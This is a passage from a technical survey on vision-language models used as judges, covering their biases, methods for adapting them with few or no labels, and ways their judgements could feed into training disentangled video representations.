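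Some of the self-preference may arise because a model that misreads an image when writing a caption misreads it again when judging the caption. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a picture of some wood as beehives with a beekeeper, though there was no beekeeper in it. Most of the other judges gave the caption a lower score than usual, but Gemini gave it full marks.

Related models also tended to favour each other. Among four models built on Qwen language models, nine of the twelve scores for one another's captions were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reuse parts of the model or its training data. Qwen3-VL's developers filtered training answers with scoring models from the same family, so such a preference could have affected which answers they kept, although Koyama and colleagues tested only captions.

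Combining judges from several model families reduced the bias towards a judge's own captions. Koyama and colleagues fitted a weighted combination of five judges, including GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B, to human ratings of captions. Without human captions for comparison, GPT-4o's preference for its own captions was 1.08 and InternVL's was 3.03. The combination's preferences for these captions were 0.23 and 0.34, respectively. It agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o on one benchmark and slightly less well on another.

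### When groups of people disagree

Checking a judge against people assumes that people broadly agree, or that their disagreements are noise. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where neither is true. A typical example is convenience-store food, which Americans often associate with low quality and people in China with fresh, reliable meals. The study paired 626 generated images with questions about food, fashion and architecture, half with American content and half with mainland Chinese content. Five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

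Raters within each group agreed well with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese raters. But the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12, and the average difference was 1.77 points. The groups did agree on which images looked American and which looked Chinese, so they recognised the same content but evaluated it differently.

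Some questions, such as whether a convenience-store meal looks appetising, have no single correct label because groups of raters apply different standards. A judge's accuracy on them is undefined until someone decides whose ratings count. A clearer rule can settle whether "dark" hair counts as brown, but a rule for appetising meals would only adopt one group's standard. Averaging doesn't help either, because if American raters give an image 2 and Chinese raters give it 4, a label of 3 is wrong for both. Most of the factors in the face videos don't have this problem, but a question such as whether a speaker is well dressed would.

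Lee and colleagues looked for questions that would divide the groups, so the correlation of −0.12 does not apply to image ratings in general. Even in their collection, both groups gave high ratings to 227 items and low ratings to 39. The gap was also smaller when the study was repeated with 30 pairs of real photographs.

Six VLM judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were closer to the Chinese ratings, with an average error of 1.03 points compared with 1.37 for the American ratings. This was largely because the judges seldom gave low ratings (only 6% to 16% of their ratings were 1 or 2), and the Chinese raters were usually the more generous group on the contested images. Where the Americans were more generous, the same tendency would have brought the judges closer to the American ratings. On the 39 items that both groups rated low, a high rating is wrong by either standard, so avoiding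 low ratings can also be an ordinary systematic error.

Telling the judges to answer as an American or a Chinese person helped somewhat. Their average error was 0.81 when the assigned culture matched the image and 1.09 when it did not. But on Chinese images, five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese ratings even when told to answer as Americans.

The tilt got worse when Lee and colleagues added five rated images to the prompt as examples, one for each rating from 1 to 5. On a scale from −1 (the Chinese ratings) to +1 (the American ratings), the judges' average position on Chinese images moved from −0.35 to between −0.44 and −0.40. It made little difference which group had rated the examples. With the examples, the judges gave more 5s but no more 1s and 2s. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

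### Errors that larger models reduce and errors that remain

The table compares smaller and larger models on seven measures of error. The Qwen comparisons are the most informative because the models belong to one family, while the other comparisons also reflect differences in training.

| Error | Study | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first image (27.8% expected) | Seo | 48.8% (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 27.3% (Qwen3-VL-8B) |
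| Naming the same slot after a swap | Zhu and colleagues | 77.5% (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 46.3% (Qwen3-VL-32B) |
| High ratings without support | Shah and colleagues | 22.3% (LFM2-VL, 450M) | 8.5% (MiniCPM-V 4.5, 8B) |
| Failing to match squiggles | Shahgir and colleagues | 71.0% (Qwen3-VL-2B) | 42.9% (Qwen3-VL-8B) |
| Lower accuracy on unnamed points than on named ones | Shahgir and colleagues | 15.2 points (Qwen3-VL-2B) | 17.4 points (Qwen3-VL-8B) |
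| Disagreeing with the designers' majority | Zhu and colleagues | 47.0% (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 46.4% (Qwen3-VL-32B) |
| Informativeness bias | Zou and colleagues | 60.2 points (LLaVA-1.6-34B) | 52.9 points (Llama 3.2 Vision 90B) |

The first four errors shrink considerably as models get larger, though the evidence on unsupported ratings is thin. Shah and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between the rate of such ratings and the logarithm of model size, but without the smallest model the correlation weakens to about −0.71, across only five models.

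The other three errors shrink little or not at all. Larger Qwen models match both named and unnamed points better, so unnamed points remain at a disadvantage. The drop in informativeness bias is small and could come from differences in training. Zou and colleagues' judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the bias may be weaker in models from late 2026.

Self-preference does not clearly decline in more capable models either. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a stronger preference for its own captions than the much smaller Gemma 3 4B did for its own (2.64 against 1.37). Cultural disagreement is different because it is in the reference labels. A better model might predict each group's ratings more accurately, but someone would still have to choose which group's ratings to use.

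## Adapting a judge with few labels or none

If a judge favours the first image or confuses dark hair with a dark room, a user can try to correct it instead of replacing it. Correction methods differ in how much of the model they change.

| Option | What changes | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | the input | ordinary access to the model |
| A rewritten prompt or rubric | the wording of the instructions | ordinary access to the model |
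| Learned prompt vectors | a few thousand numbers that replace words | the model's weights |
| Adapters | small layers added to the model | the model's weights |
| Full fine-tuning | all the weights | the model's weights |

(Researchers can also leave the VLM alone and use a Gaussian process, a statistical method of interpolation, to spread a few expert labels over similar images.)

Adapting a judge also requires some evidence of what people mean by "brown hair" or "a better image". Human labels provide this directly. Training without them can make the judge more consistent but no more correct.

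### Examples in the prompt

The smallest change is to put a few labelled images before the question, as Barami and colleagues' tagger allows. However, *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which performance dropped sharply once a prompt held more than five to ten images. Two examples for each of the eight hair colours would take 16 images. Those studies tested models up to about GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models may handle more.

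This method depends on the people who chose the labels, but the model may learn something other than their judgments from the examples. When Lee and colleagues added five rated images to the prompt, the judges' cultural bias increased, whichever group had supplied the ratings.

### Prompts rewritten by a language model

Labelled images can also be used to test a prompt without appearing in it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Vision-Language Models*, had ChatGPT improve the text template that CLIP fills with category names. They took about a million web captions and replaced a noun phrase in each with a blank, so "a photo of a dog on grass" might become "a photo of a {} on grass". The program measured the accuracy of 100 of these templates on the labelled images, showed ChatGPT the best 15 and the worst 15, and asked for a better one. It then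 added the new template to the pool and asked again.

With one labelled image per category, this search raised CLIP's average accuracy on 11 datasets from 56% with the best caption template to 61%. That was 1.5 points better than learned prompt vectors. The winning templates were readable and also worked on other versions of CLIP. But the search took 10,000 requests to ChatGPT per dataset, with 20 restarts, 50 resets per restart and ten rounds per reset.

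Pan and colleagues applied the idea to generative judges. Their program runs the judge on labelled images, collects up to ten mistakes, and gives them to a language model (OpenAI's o3), which rewrites the judge's instructions. To avoid overloading o3 with images, a VLM first describes each one in words. An ordinary caption, such as "a woman waving", might leave out the sixth finger that made people reject the image, so the program also tunes the prompt that requests the descriptions. If $p$ is the judge's current prompt and $p'$ is the version that o3 writes from descriptions made with prompt $q$, the score of $q$ is the average fall in the judge's error:

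$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L_i(p) - L_i(p')\right]$$

Here the loss $L_i(p)$ measures how far the judgement made with prompt $p$ is from the human label for the $i$-th of $n$ images. A description prompt scores well if its descriptions contain enough information for o3 to fix the judge.

With Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge, tuning raised macro-F1 from 0.65 to 0.80 on spotting unsafe images and from 0.71 to 0.82 on judging whether an image matches its text. Giving o3 the original images produced smaller gains, to 0.70 and 0.74. Scores stayed low after tuning on two datasets with rating scales, at 0.29 on ImageReward, which has five levels, and 0.17 on AGIN, which rates how natural images look on seven levels. The gains also depended on the judge, and Llama 4 Scout improved only from 0.75 to 0.77 on text matching. Such tuning doesn't need a large collection of images. Developers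 have optimised a prompt for detecting artifacts on about 200.

In both methods, a language model writes prompts, which are then evaluated against human labels. Bad prompts take time to test but are then discarded.

### Rubrics derived from preferences

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) turns preferences between images into written criteria. It starts from about 100 image pairs, each with one image marked as preferred. For each pair, a VLM writes five candidate rubrics that explain the preference. A second VLM call applies each rubric to the same pair to check whether it picks the preferred image. If it doesn't, the program revises the rubric up to five times and discards it if it still fails. A language model merges the surviving rubrics into one document, which goes into the judge's prompt for every later comparison.

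The check is weak because each rubric had to explain only the pair it was written for, and the answer was known when it was written. About 87% of the rubrics passed at the first attempt. On new pairs from HPDv3, a large collection of human preferences, the merged rubric raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 67.2% to 70.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 76.6% to 78.3%. Gemini without a rubric scored 75.9% in a separate experiment, so its gain of 1.7 points is not much larger than the 0.7-point difference between two runs of the same judge. With 20 candidates per pair instead of five, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 74.4%.

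The paper also swapped the two images in every pair. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost after the swap, with the average accuracy over both orders in brackets. In the last column, the prompt that requests the rubric also contains human preferences and the reasons for them.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-generated rubric | Rubric with human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
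| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.6 (67.2%) | 31.6 (70.2%) | 10.3 (85.0%) |
| GPT-5 | 32.6 (72.4%) | 28.2 (76.1%) | 9.3 (88.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.2 (76.6%) | 27.8 (78.3%) | 8.9 (90.8%) |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.5% on HPDv3 with each pair of images in the dataset's own order and 49.9% with the order reversed. This gap can arise only if the preferred image is usually in the same slot. If it were first in half the pairs, a bias toward the first slot would help and hurt equally often in either order. HPDv3's own order therefore inflates the score of a judge that favors the slot where the preferred image usually appears.

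Self-generated criteria left most of the position bias in place, even for the strongest model. The human examples removed over two thirds of it and also improved accuracy by a surprising amount. With a few examples, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 85.0% on this benchmark, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3, a much stronger model trained on a large collection of preferences. The examples came from the benchmark's own training data, so they may have conveyed its raters' particular preferences, and the gain could be smaller elsewhere.

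The paper calls the version without human examples zero-shot, but its rubrics still start from marked pairs. They therefore depend on the judgments of whoever or whatever marked the pairs, and cover only the differences that decided those judgments. The published rubric for image generation, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, has ten themes, including plausible anatomy, consistent lighting and legible text. None of them covers whether the image shows what was requested. The judge does receive the request, but an image of a blue cup beside a red plate could satisfy all ten themes even if the request was for something else.

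### Learned prompt vectors

Prompt tuning replaces the words of a prompt with numbers learned from labelled images. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for CLIP with a method called CoOp. CLIP's accuracy had proved very sensitive to small changes in wording. On one dataset, adding "a" before the category name raised accuracy by more than five points.

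CLIP converts each word of a prompt into a vector before its text encoder processes the sequence. CoOp keeps the vector $c_i$ for the name of category $i$ but replaces "a photo of a" with $M$ learnable vectors, which all categories share:

$$t_i = [v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_M, c_i]$$

The text encoder $g$ turns this sequence into one embedding, which CoOp compares with the embedding $f$ of the image. A softmax converts the similarities for all $K$ categories into probabilities:

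$$p(y = i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(g(t_i), f)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(\cos(g(t_j), f)/\tau\right)}$$

CLIP learned the temperature $\tau$ in its original training. It is about 0.01, so small differences in similarity change the probabilities a lot. Suppose a photograph of a brown-haired woman has a cosine of 0.24 with "brown hair" and 0.25 with "grey hair", and these are the only options. The probability of brown is then 0.27.

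Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for the correct label $y$, averaged over the labelled images. For this photograph the loss is 1.31. The program works backwards through the text encoder to calculate how a small change to each number in $v_1, \ldots, v_M$ would change the loss, then adjusts the vectors to reduce it. If the cosines become 0.26 for brown and 0.24 for grey, the probability of brown rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. CLIP stays fixed, so with 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, training adjusts only 8,192 numbers.

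One or two labelled images per category were enough to beat hand-written prompts on average over 11 datasets. With 16 per category, the average gain was about 15 points. The gain exceeded 45 points on satellite images, where CLIP's original prompts gave poor accuracy, but it was small on pets and food. At 16 per category, the eight hair colours would require 128 labelled clips.

The method learns from the labels, including their mistakes. Zhou, Yang and colleagues blame the weak result for food on wrong labels in the training data. If an annotator calls black hair "dark" half the time, the learned vectors will reproduce that habit as far as they can. Nobody can check the vectors by reading them. The words closest to the vectors for pets included "fluffy" and "paw", but together they made no sense.

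### Categories that training left out

Because the vectors are shared, a user can attach them to a category that had no labelled images. The standard objection to prompt tuning is that they work badly on such categories, because training optimizes them only to separate the categories it includes. For example, vectors tuned on black, brown and blonde hair may lose information that CLIP needs to distinguish green hair from blue.

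Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), who invented CoOp, demonstrated the problem in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*. They trained CoOp on some of each dataset's categories (the base categories) and tested it on the others. Compared with CLIP's hand-written prompts, CoOp raised average accuracy on the base categories from 69.3% to 82.7% but lowered it on the new ones from 74.2% to 63.2%. The comparison is slightly unfair to CoOp because OpenAI had tuned the hand-written prompts using all the categories, but that is unlikely to explain a loss of 11 points.

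Their remedy, CoCoOp, adapts the prompt to each image by using a small network to compute an extra vector from the image and adding it to the learned ones. This recovered most of the loss, but it is doubtful that adapting to the image is the reason. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaced the image-based vector with fixed random noise, and accuracy improved on both base and new categories. Information about the categories was more useful than information about the single image.

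Later methods mostly try to keep the adapted model close to the original CLIP. For example, *DiscoVL* (Dong, Li and Li, 2026) inserts five learned vectors into the upper layers of both encoders and reads two results from the image encoder. One is CLIP's usual summary of the image, which a penalty keeps similar to the summary from the unmodified CLIP. The other comes from the inserted vectors and can specialise. For base categories, DiscoVL combines the predictions from both, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. For new categories, it uses only the usual summary. The paper calls this disentanglement, but the method separates general features from task-specific ones and does not separate individual semantic factors such as hair colour and lighting.

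The table shows average accuracy over the same 11 datasets, with 16 labelled images per base category. MMRL is the 2025 method that DiscoVL builds on.

| Method | Base categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-written prompts | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% |
| MMRL | 85.7% | 77.2% |
| DiscoVL | 86.0% | 77.6% |

On average, therefore, current methods no longer have to give up accuracy on new categories. DiscoVL's lead over MMRL is small, and its 3.4-point advantage over the original CLIP is uneven. Almost half of that advantage comes from satellite images, where accuracy on new categories rose from 64.1% to 81.2%. On flowers it didn't rise (77.7% against CLIP's 77.8%). DiscoVL was also tested on four variants of ImageNet, for 15 benchmarks in total, and beat MMRL on those four by 0.24 points on average.

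DiscoVL's rule also requires the user to know whether the categories are old or new. That is easy when the two sets are separate, as in these tests. It is less clear what to do when someone adds "green" to a list of hair colours the model has already learned.

New kinds of image have been less of a problem than new categories. With four vectors and a larger image encoder, CoOp prompts learned on ImageNet photographs beat the hand-written prompt on all four ImageNet variants, including sketches (47.9% against 46.2%). This is mildly encouraging for a judge whose inputs will change as a generator improves. But the sketches weren't made to exploit CLIP's errors, and a generator in training might produce images that do.

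### Adapters and fine-tuning

An adapter adds small trainable parts to a frozen model. The most common type, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $B$ has 16 columns, $A$ and $B$ together have less than 1% as many numbers as $W$.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, used LoRA to build LLaVA-Reward from Phi-3.5-vision, a small VLM. They trained one adapter each for text-image alignment, visual artifacts and safety, so a user can switch criteria without loading another model. The judge outputs a score instead of words, and is trained on human preferences to score the preferred image higher than the other. The trainable parts add about 8% to the model's size.

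On safety, LLaVA-Reward picked the right image in 55.2% of pairs and GPT-4o in 35.3%, counting ties as mistakes. With ties excluded, GPT-4o was right every time and LLaVA-Reward 92.1% of the time. The adapted judge scored higher with ties included because it chose an image more often, which matters for training but doesn't mean it recognised unsafe images better. Its scoring layer also has direct access to the image features. Removing that connection lowered the safety score from 55.2% to 39.7% but slightly improved the score for matching text.

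Fine-tuning the model itself can improve a judge more, but it can also do more damage. When the CoOp researchers fine-tuned CLIP's whole image encoder on 16 images per ImageNet category, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 18.3%. Larger datasets avoid that collapse, but they fall outside the few-label setting. Wu, Kan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-30B on about 33,500 labelled examples from six sets of yes-or-no questions, and its macro-F1 on spotting unsafe images rose from 73 to 89.

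The fine-tuned judge then failed when the question format changed. When it had to choose the safer of two images instead of answering "yes" or "no" about one, it scored 49, compared with 73 for the model without fine-tuning. This resembles CoOp's problem with new categories, except that the judge had overfitted to the question format. A second version scored 82 on the paired images. It wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and training rewarded it when the verdict matched the human label, without prescribing the reasoning. Both versions learned from the same human labels, so good labels alone don't guarantee that a judge can apply what it learned to a new question format.

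### Judges trained on their own answers

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge without any human preference labels. They started with Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and about 100,000 questions about images, and had the model generate pairs of better and worse answers.

For questions with long answers, the model writes a description and then rewrites it with deliberate errors. In one example, glass skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys become brick buildings of 10 to 15. The original counts as better, though it may also contain mistakes. For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. If the most common answer occurs at least five times, it counts as better, and a different answer chosen at random counts as worse.

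The model then judges each pair in both orders and explains its choice. The program keeps only the pairs that the model judged as expected both times, and trains the model on its explanations for those pairs. The improved model then repeats the process. In the first round, the program kept 19% of the data, less than the 25% it would have kept if the model had guessed at random, as one would expect from a judge with a strong position bias. By the fourth round, it kept 43%.

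After four rounds, the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 38.3% to 53.8% (the abstract gives 51%), about the same as the 90B version of Llama 3.2 but below GPT-4o's 62.4%. Its accuracy at detecting invented content rose from 30.4% to 51.4%. These gains are large, but they mostly took the judge from well below the 50% expected from random guessing to slightly above it. On Multimodal RewardBench, its average rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%.

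The failures follow from how the pairs were made. Accuracy on safety barely rose, from 31.7% to 32.9%, because no pair contrasted a harmful answer with a harmless one. Accuracy on general judgements stayed at 59%. Within that category, correctness on NoCaps, a captioning set with unusually varied objects, fell from 58% to 52%, which the paper attributes to the narrower range of images in the training data.

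Without human preference labels, the method relies on two assumptions. The first is that a description gets worse when the model deliberately changes its details. This is usually true, and it depends on the model having learned from human text what words such as "brick" and "glass" mean. The second, riskier assumption is that the most common answer is correct. If the model overlooks a thin pair of glasses in 12 of 16 attempts, "no glasses" becomes the preferred answer and training reinforces the mistake.

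Using majority answers produced a better judge than using the datasets' correct answers, by about 9% on the two groups of questions tested. This was partly because more pairs survived the filter. Some advantage remained with equal amounts of data, and the researchers suspect that a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons, such as its style, and then learn from those reasons. So correct labels don't ensure good explanations, but the result doesn't show that consensus would correct an error the model makes consistently. Training also involved some human judgement, because the researchers decided when to stop by checking progress on the two benchmarks, whose labels come partly from people.

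A separate model can provide more reliable feedback. *Feedback-Driven Vision-Language Alignment with Minimal Human Supervision* (Giannone, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one to improve VLMs that write captions. The researchers warn that a model that keeps refining its own descriptions without outside feedback can collapse. Judges face the same problem. In the paper's method, the VLM describes an image, and an object detector searches the image for the things mentioned. The VLM then writes a new description with the detected positions in its prompt. Training uses the descriptions that the detector's information changed most. With 1,000 images and no human captions, this improved captioning scores by 14% on average and reduced the number of invented objects.

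The detector also makes mistakes, but they needn't be the same as the VLM's, so it can catch errors that 16 answers from one model would share. It learned from boxes that people drew around objects, so the method still relies indirectly on human labels. Those labels help only with things that a detector can locate, such as a speaker's glasses, and not with whether the light is warm or the hair is brown.

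## The argument for feedback and the ways it can enter training

Adapting a judge improves its answers but doesn't change the model it judges. In two sentences of an appendix on future work, Barami and colleagues suggest also using VLMs as "feedback modules" that supply a signal for contrastive, reinforcement-based or hybrid training objectives, to guide disentanglement that would otherwise be unsupervised. They concede that this feedback would still be imperfect, and they did not test the idea. Nobody appears to have published a direct test on this kind of video model since, although two later studies, one on images and one on robot videos, come close to testing parts of it.

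Spelled out, the argument for the proposal needs four premises:

1. Unlabelled data and a generic training objective do not determine which factors people mean.
2. A VLM's judgements carry information about those factors.
3. This information can enter a training objective at a bearable cost.
4. Training on it improves the factors themselves and not only the judge's score.

### What unlabelled data leave open

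The support for premise 1 is the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, and its exact assumptions matter. The data come from $d > 1$ hidden factors $g = (g_1, \ldots, g_d)$ whose joint density is a product, $p(g) = \prod_i p(g_i)$, so the factors are continuous and independent. The learner sees only the samples that these factors generate. Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $m$, mapping the range of $g$ onto itself, such that

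$$P(g \le u) = P(m(g) \le u) \;\text{ for all } u, \qquad \frac{\partial m_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \;\text{ almost everywhere, for all } i, j$$

The 45-degree rotation of age and lighting is one such function. The first condition means that unlabelled clips provide no way to distinguish $g$ from $m(g)$. The second means that a representation that is perfectly disentangled for one is completely entangled for the other.

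One objection is that face videos don't meet these assumptions. Hair colour takes eight discrete values, so it has no density. The factors also aren't independent, since grey hair is correlated with age and facial hair with sex. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but proved only the independent case. They also point out that known relations between samples, which video provides, can help a learner. On 3D Shapes, a plain VAE with no labels in its objective averaged 0.933 on the four disentanglement scores.

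But time separates only static factors from dynamic ones. Sex and hair colour both stay constant throughout a clip, so the order of the frames does nothing to make a model store them in different positions. The VAE's success also depended on labels. For each method and dataset, Barami and colleagues sampled about 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best score on validation clips, which can't be computed without labels. So premise 1 holds in a weaker form than the theorem. A generic objective may find the intended factors, but without labels nobody can rely on it to do so or tell when it has.

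A different objection is that labels are needed but need not come from a VLM. The theorem no longer applies once the learner sees some factor values, and a few may be enough. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* reports training more than 52,000 models on four simple, controlled datasets. A set of 100 labelled images was enough to pick out well-disentangled models, and adding the labels to the training objective worked better still in 70.5% of trials. One person can label 100 images in an afternoon. If that were enough for face videos, a VLM's 1.7 million labels would be unnecessary. However, the factors in those datasets were few, visible and known in advance, and nobody has shown that 100 labels are enough for real faces.

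### How errors compound across factors

The case against premise 2 is that the labels contain too many errors. If GPT-4o judged the six factors it discovered with the accuracies measured on 100 clips, and its errors were independent, the share of clips with all six labels right would be

$$0.92 \times 0.81 \times 0.84 \times 1.00 \times 0.72 \times 0.63 \approx 0.28$$

With the five factors the researchers added by hand, the share falls to 13%. The errors are probably not independent, because a dark or blurry clip can spoil several labels at once. The true share for six factors could be anywhere from zero to 63%, depending on how the errors overlap. The upper limit is the accuracy of the weakest factor.

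Training seldom needs a whole row of labels to be right, though. The average clip has 4.9 correct labels out of six, and each label can enter the objective separately. Accuracy also understates how much a label with many possible values conveys. If all $K$ values are equally common and the errors are spread evenly, a label with accuracy $a$ carries this many bits of information about the true value:

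$$I = \log_2 K + a \log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{K-1}$$

For shirt colour, with ten values and an accuracy of 0.63, this gives 1.2 bits. A perfect label for sex carries at most 1 bit, and a perfect label for glasses carries only 0.29 bits if one clip in twenty shows them. The 1.2 figure is rough because real shirt colours aren't equally common, but it is well above zero.

Training on a few labels also tolerates some noise. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* replaced 10% of the factor values with random ones, and disentanglement hardly suffered. Reducing every factor to at most five values did little harm either, and the paper recommends labelling many factors coarsely over labelling a few precisely. This suggests that merging "dark" with "black" would hardly hurt. But GPT-4o was wrong about lighting in 28% of clips and about shirt colour in 37%, and its errors are unlikely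 to be random, which matters a great deal once a model can exploit them.

A VLM that gives useful judgements on one task may not do so on another. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested how well VLMs choose which of two images is closer to an agent's goal. When the prompt asked only for the choice, MiniCPM-o 2.6 was right 72% of the time on milking a cow in a video game, but 44% on a task called Pass Water. Asking for an explanation first raised accuracy on one robot task from 54% to 73% and lowered it on shearing a sheep from 72% to 58%. So premise 2 needs checking for each factor and each prompt.

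### The price of a judgement

There are two objections to premise 3. Zhou and colleagues, who built LLaVA-Reward, argue that judges with long, detailed instructions are too expensive to run inside reinforcement learning. Also, a judge that returns only text through a company's API provides no gradient.

There are two ways to reduce the computation that labelling requires. Labels for existing clips can be computed once and reused in every pass over the data, and a smaller VLM can be trained to do a large one's work. In *Omni-Attribute*, Chen, Siarohin and colleagues (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter model to label a set of image pairs under long instructions, then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the results. The smaller model did not need the long instructions, so its input was 3.1 times shorter and it labelled each pair 6.3 times faster. Neither method removes the computation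 needed to judge outputs that a model produces during training. The amount of that computation depends on how the judgements enter the objective.

### What would confirm the fourth premise

Experiments have to test Premise 4. A rise in the judge's own score isn't sufficient evidence, because the score would also rise if the model had learned to exploit the judge's errors. The evidence has to come from people, reference labels or success at some further task. A single measure of disentanglement may not be enough either. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of Locatello and colleagues' study, found that such measures sometimes disagree and that their estimates differ systematically.

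The robot study comes closest to a test with an independent outcome. *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn actions from videos without action labels. One network compresses two consecutive frames into a short code, and another predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. If only the robot arm moves, the code ends up describing the arm's action. When Nikulin and colleagues played videos behind a simulated arm, the code also recorded the background, and robots trained on these codes almost never succeeded. The training objective did not specify that the arm's movement was the change that mattered, which is the problem described in premise 1.

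Performance recovered when the prediction target was a copy of the next frame without the distracting background. Real videos have no such copy, so Nikulin and colleagues instead used a VLM's internal representation of the next frame and prompted the VLM to ignore the background and focus on the arm and the object. This raised the success rate up to six-fold. The VLM doesn't score task success, so the improvement was real. However, the VLM supplied only representations, not judgements, and the researchers used the true actions to choose the VLM and the prompt. Molmo was consistently the best of the VLMs and Gemma 3 the worst, and some newer models did worse than older ones.

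### Five routes into the objective

Judgements can enter training in at least five ways, which differ in what the VLM has to supply and how often it has to run.

| Route | What the VLM supplies | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels as targets | a value for each factor of a clip | once, before training |
| Contrastive pairs | the factors that two clips share or differ in | once, before training |
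| Gradient of a score | a score and its gradient | at every step |
| Preference pairs | the better of two outputs | before training or at intervals |
| Policy gradient | a reward for each output | at every step |

**Labels as targets.** The simplest route adds a cross-entropy term to the model's ordinary loss. In the version in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, one latent number $z_i$ stands for each factor, and the term is

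$$L_{\text{label}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[v_i \log \sigma(z_i) + (1-v_i)\log\left(1-\sigma(z_i)\right)\right]$$

Here $v_i$ is the labelled value, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps $z_i$ to the same range. A squared-error term did significantly worse. The formula suits factors with a natural order, such as age. For hair colour, a small classifier could take the positions $J_i$ as input and predict a probability for each of the eight values, with the VLM's label as the target.

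This term rewards a model for storing hair colour in the right positions but doesn't penalise it for also storing hair colour elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, stronger supervision brought the representation closer to one number per factor. But when the labels covered only two of the factors, training on 100 labelled images was no better than using them to select a model. A tagger that misses a factor, as GPT-4o missed age, also produces labels that cover only some of the factors.

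**Contrastive pairs.** A VLM can also compare two clips without naming any values, and the tagger's discovery step already collects answers of this kind. Researchers have long trained models on such comparisons. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (Chen and Batmanghelich, 2019) needs only a "yes" or "no" on whether two samples are similar in one factor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) studies pairs that share some factors and differ in others. However, *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017), which uses labels for which attribute changed between two images, warns that in general nothing guarantees that a model will separate all the factors. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) develops a theory of when weak labels do provide a guarantee.

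*Omni-Attribute* is the nearest thing to a test of this route with a VLM's labels. Its encoder receives an image and the name of an attribute, and outputs a representation of that attribute alone. Suppose the VLM has found that images $x$ and $y$ share a hair colour $h$ but differ in lighting $l$. Let $\psi(a,b) = \exp\left(\cos(e(x,a),\, e(y,b))/\tau\right)$, where $e(x,a)$ is the representation of attribute $a$ in image $x$ and $\tau$ is a temperature. The contrastive loss is

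$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{\psi(h,h)}{\psi(h,h)+\psi(h,l)+\psi(l,h)+\psi(l,l)}$$

If all four cosines are equal, the loss is $\log 4$, or 1.39. If the two representations of hair colour have a cosine of 0.9 and the other three combinations have cosines of 0.3, with $\tau = 0.1$, the loss drops to 0.007. A second loss requires a generator to rebuild $y$ from the shared attributes of $x$, so that the representations keep enough detail.

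Without the contrastive loss, shared and differing attributes were about equally similar across the two images (the gap in cosine similarity was −0.002), so the encoder was ignoring the attribute's name. With the loss, the gap was 0.608. That gap alone is little evidence about premise 4, since the loss directly trains it. The quality of images generated from the representations, as rated by GPT-4o, rose only from 0.774 to 0.789. A higher temperature widened the gap to 0.738 but lowered the quality to 0.761, so a wider gap didn't always mean a more useful representation. Ten human raters preferred the full system to other encoders and editing models, though that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Some factors also stayed entangled. When Chen, Siarohin and colleagues transferred Vincent van Gogh's identity to a new picture, his hairstyle usually transferred too.

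Deriving pairs from separate labels compounds labelling errors. Suppose the ten shirt colours are equally common, and GPT-4o labels 63% of clips correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine colours. Two clips with the same label then have the same shirt colour only 41% of the time ($0.63^2 + 0.37^2/9$). Asking the VLM about both clips together may work better, but nobody has measured this on the face videos.

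**Gradient of a score.** If the judge's weights are available, a program can work backwards through the judge and then through the model that made the output. For an output $\hat{x}$ and a score $s$, a model with parameters $\theta$ receives

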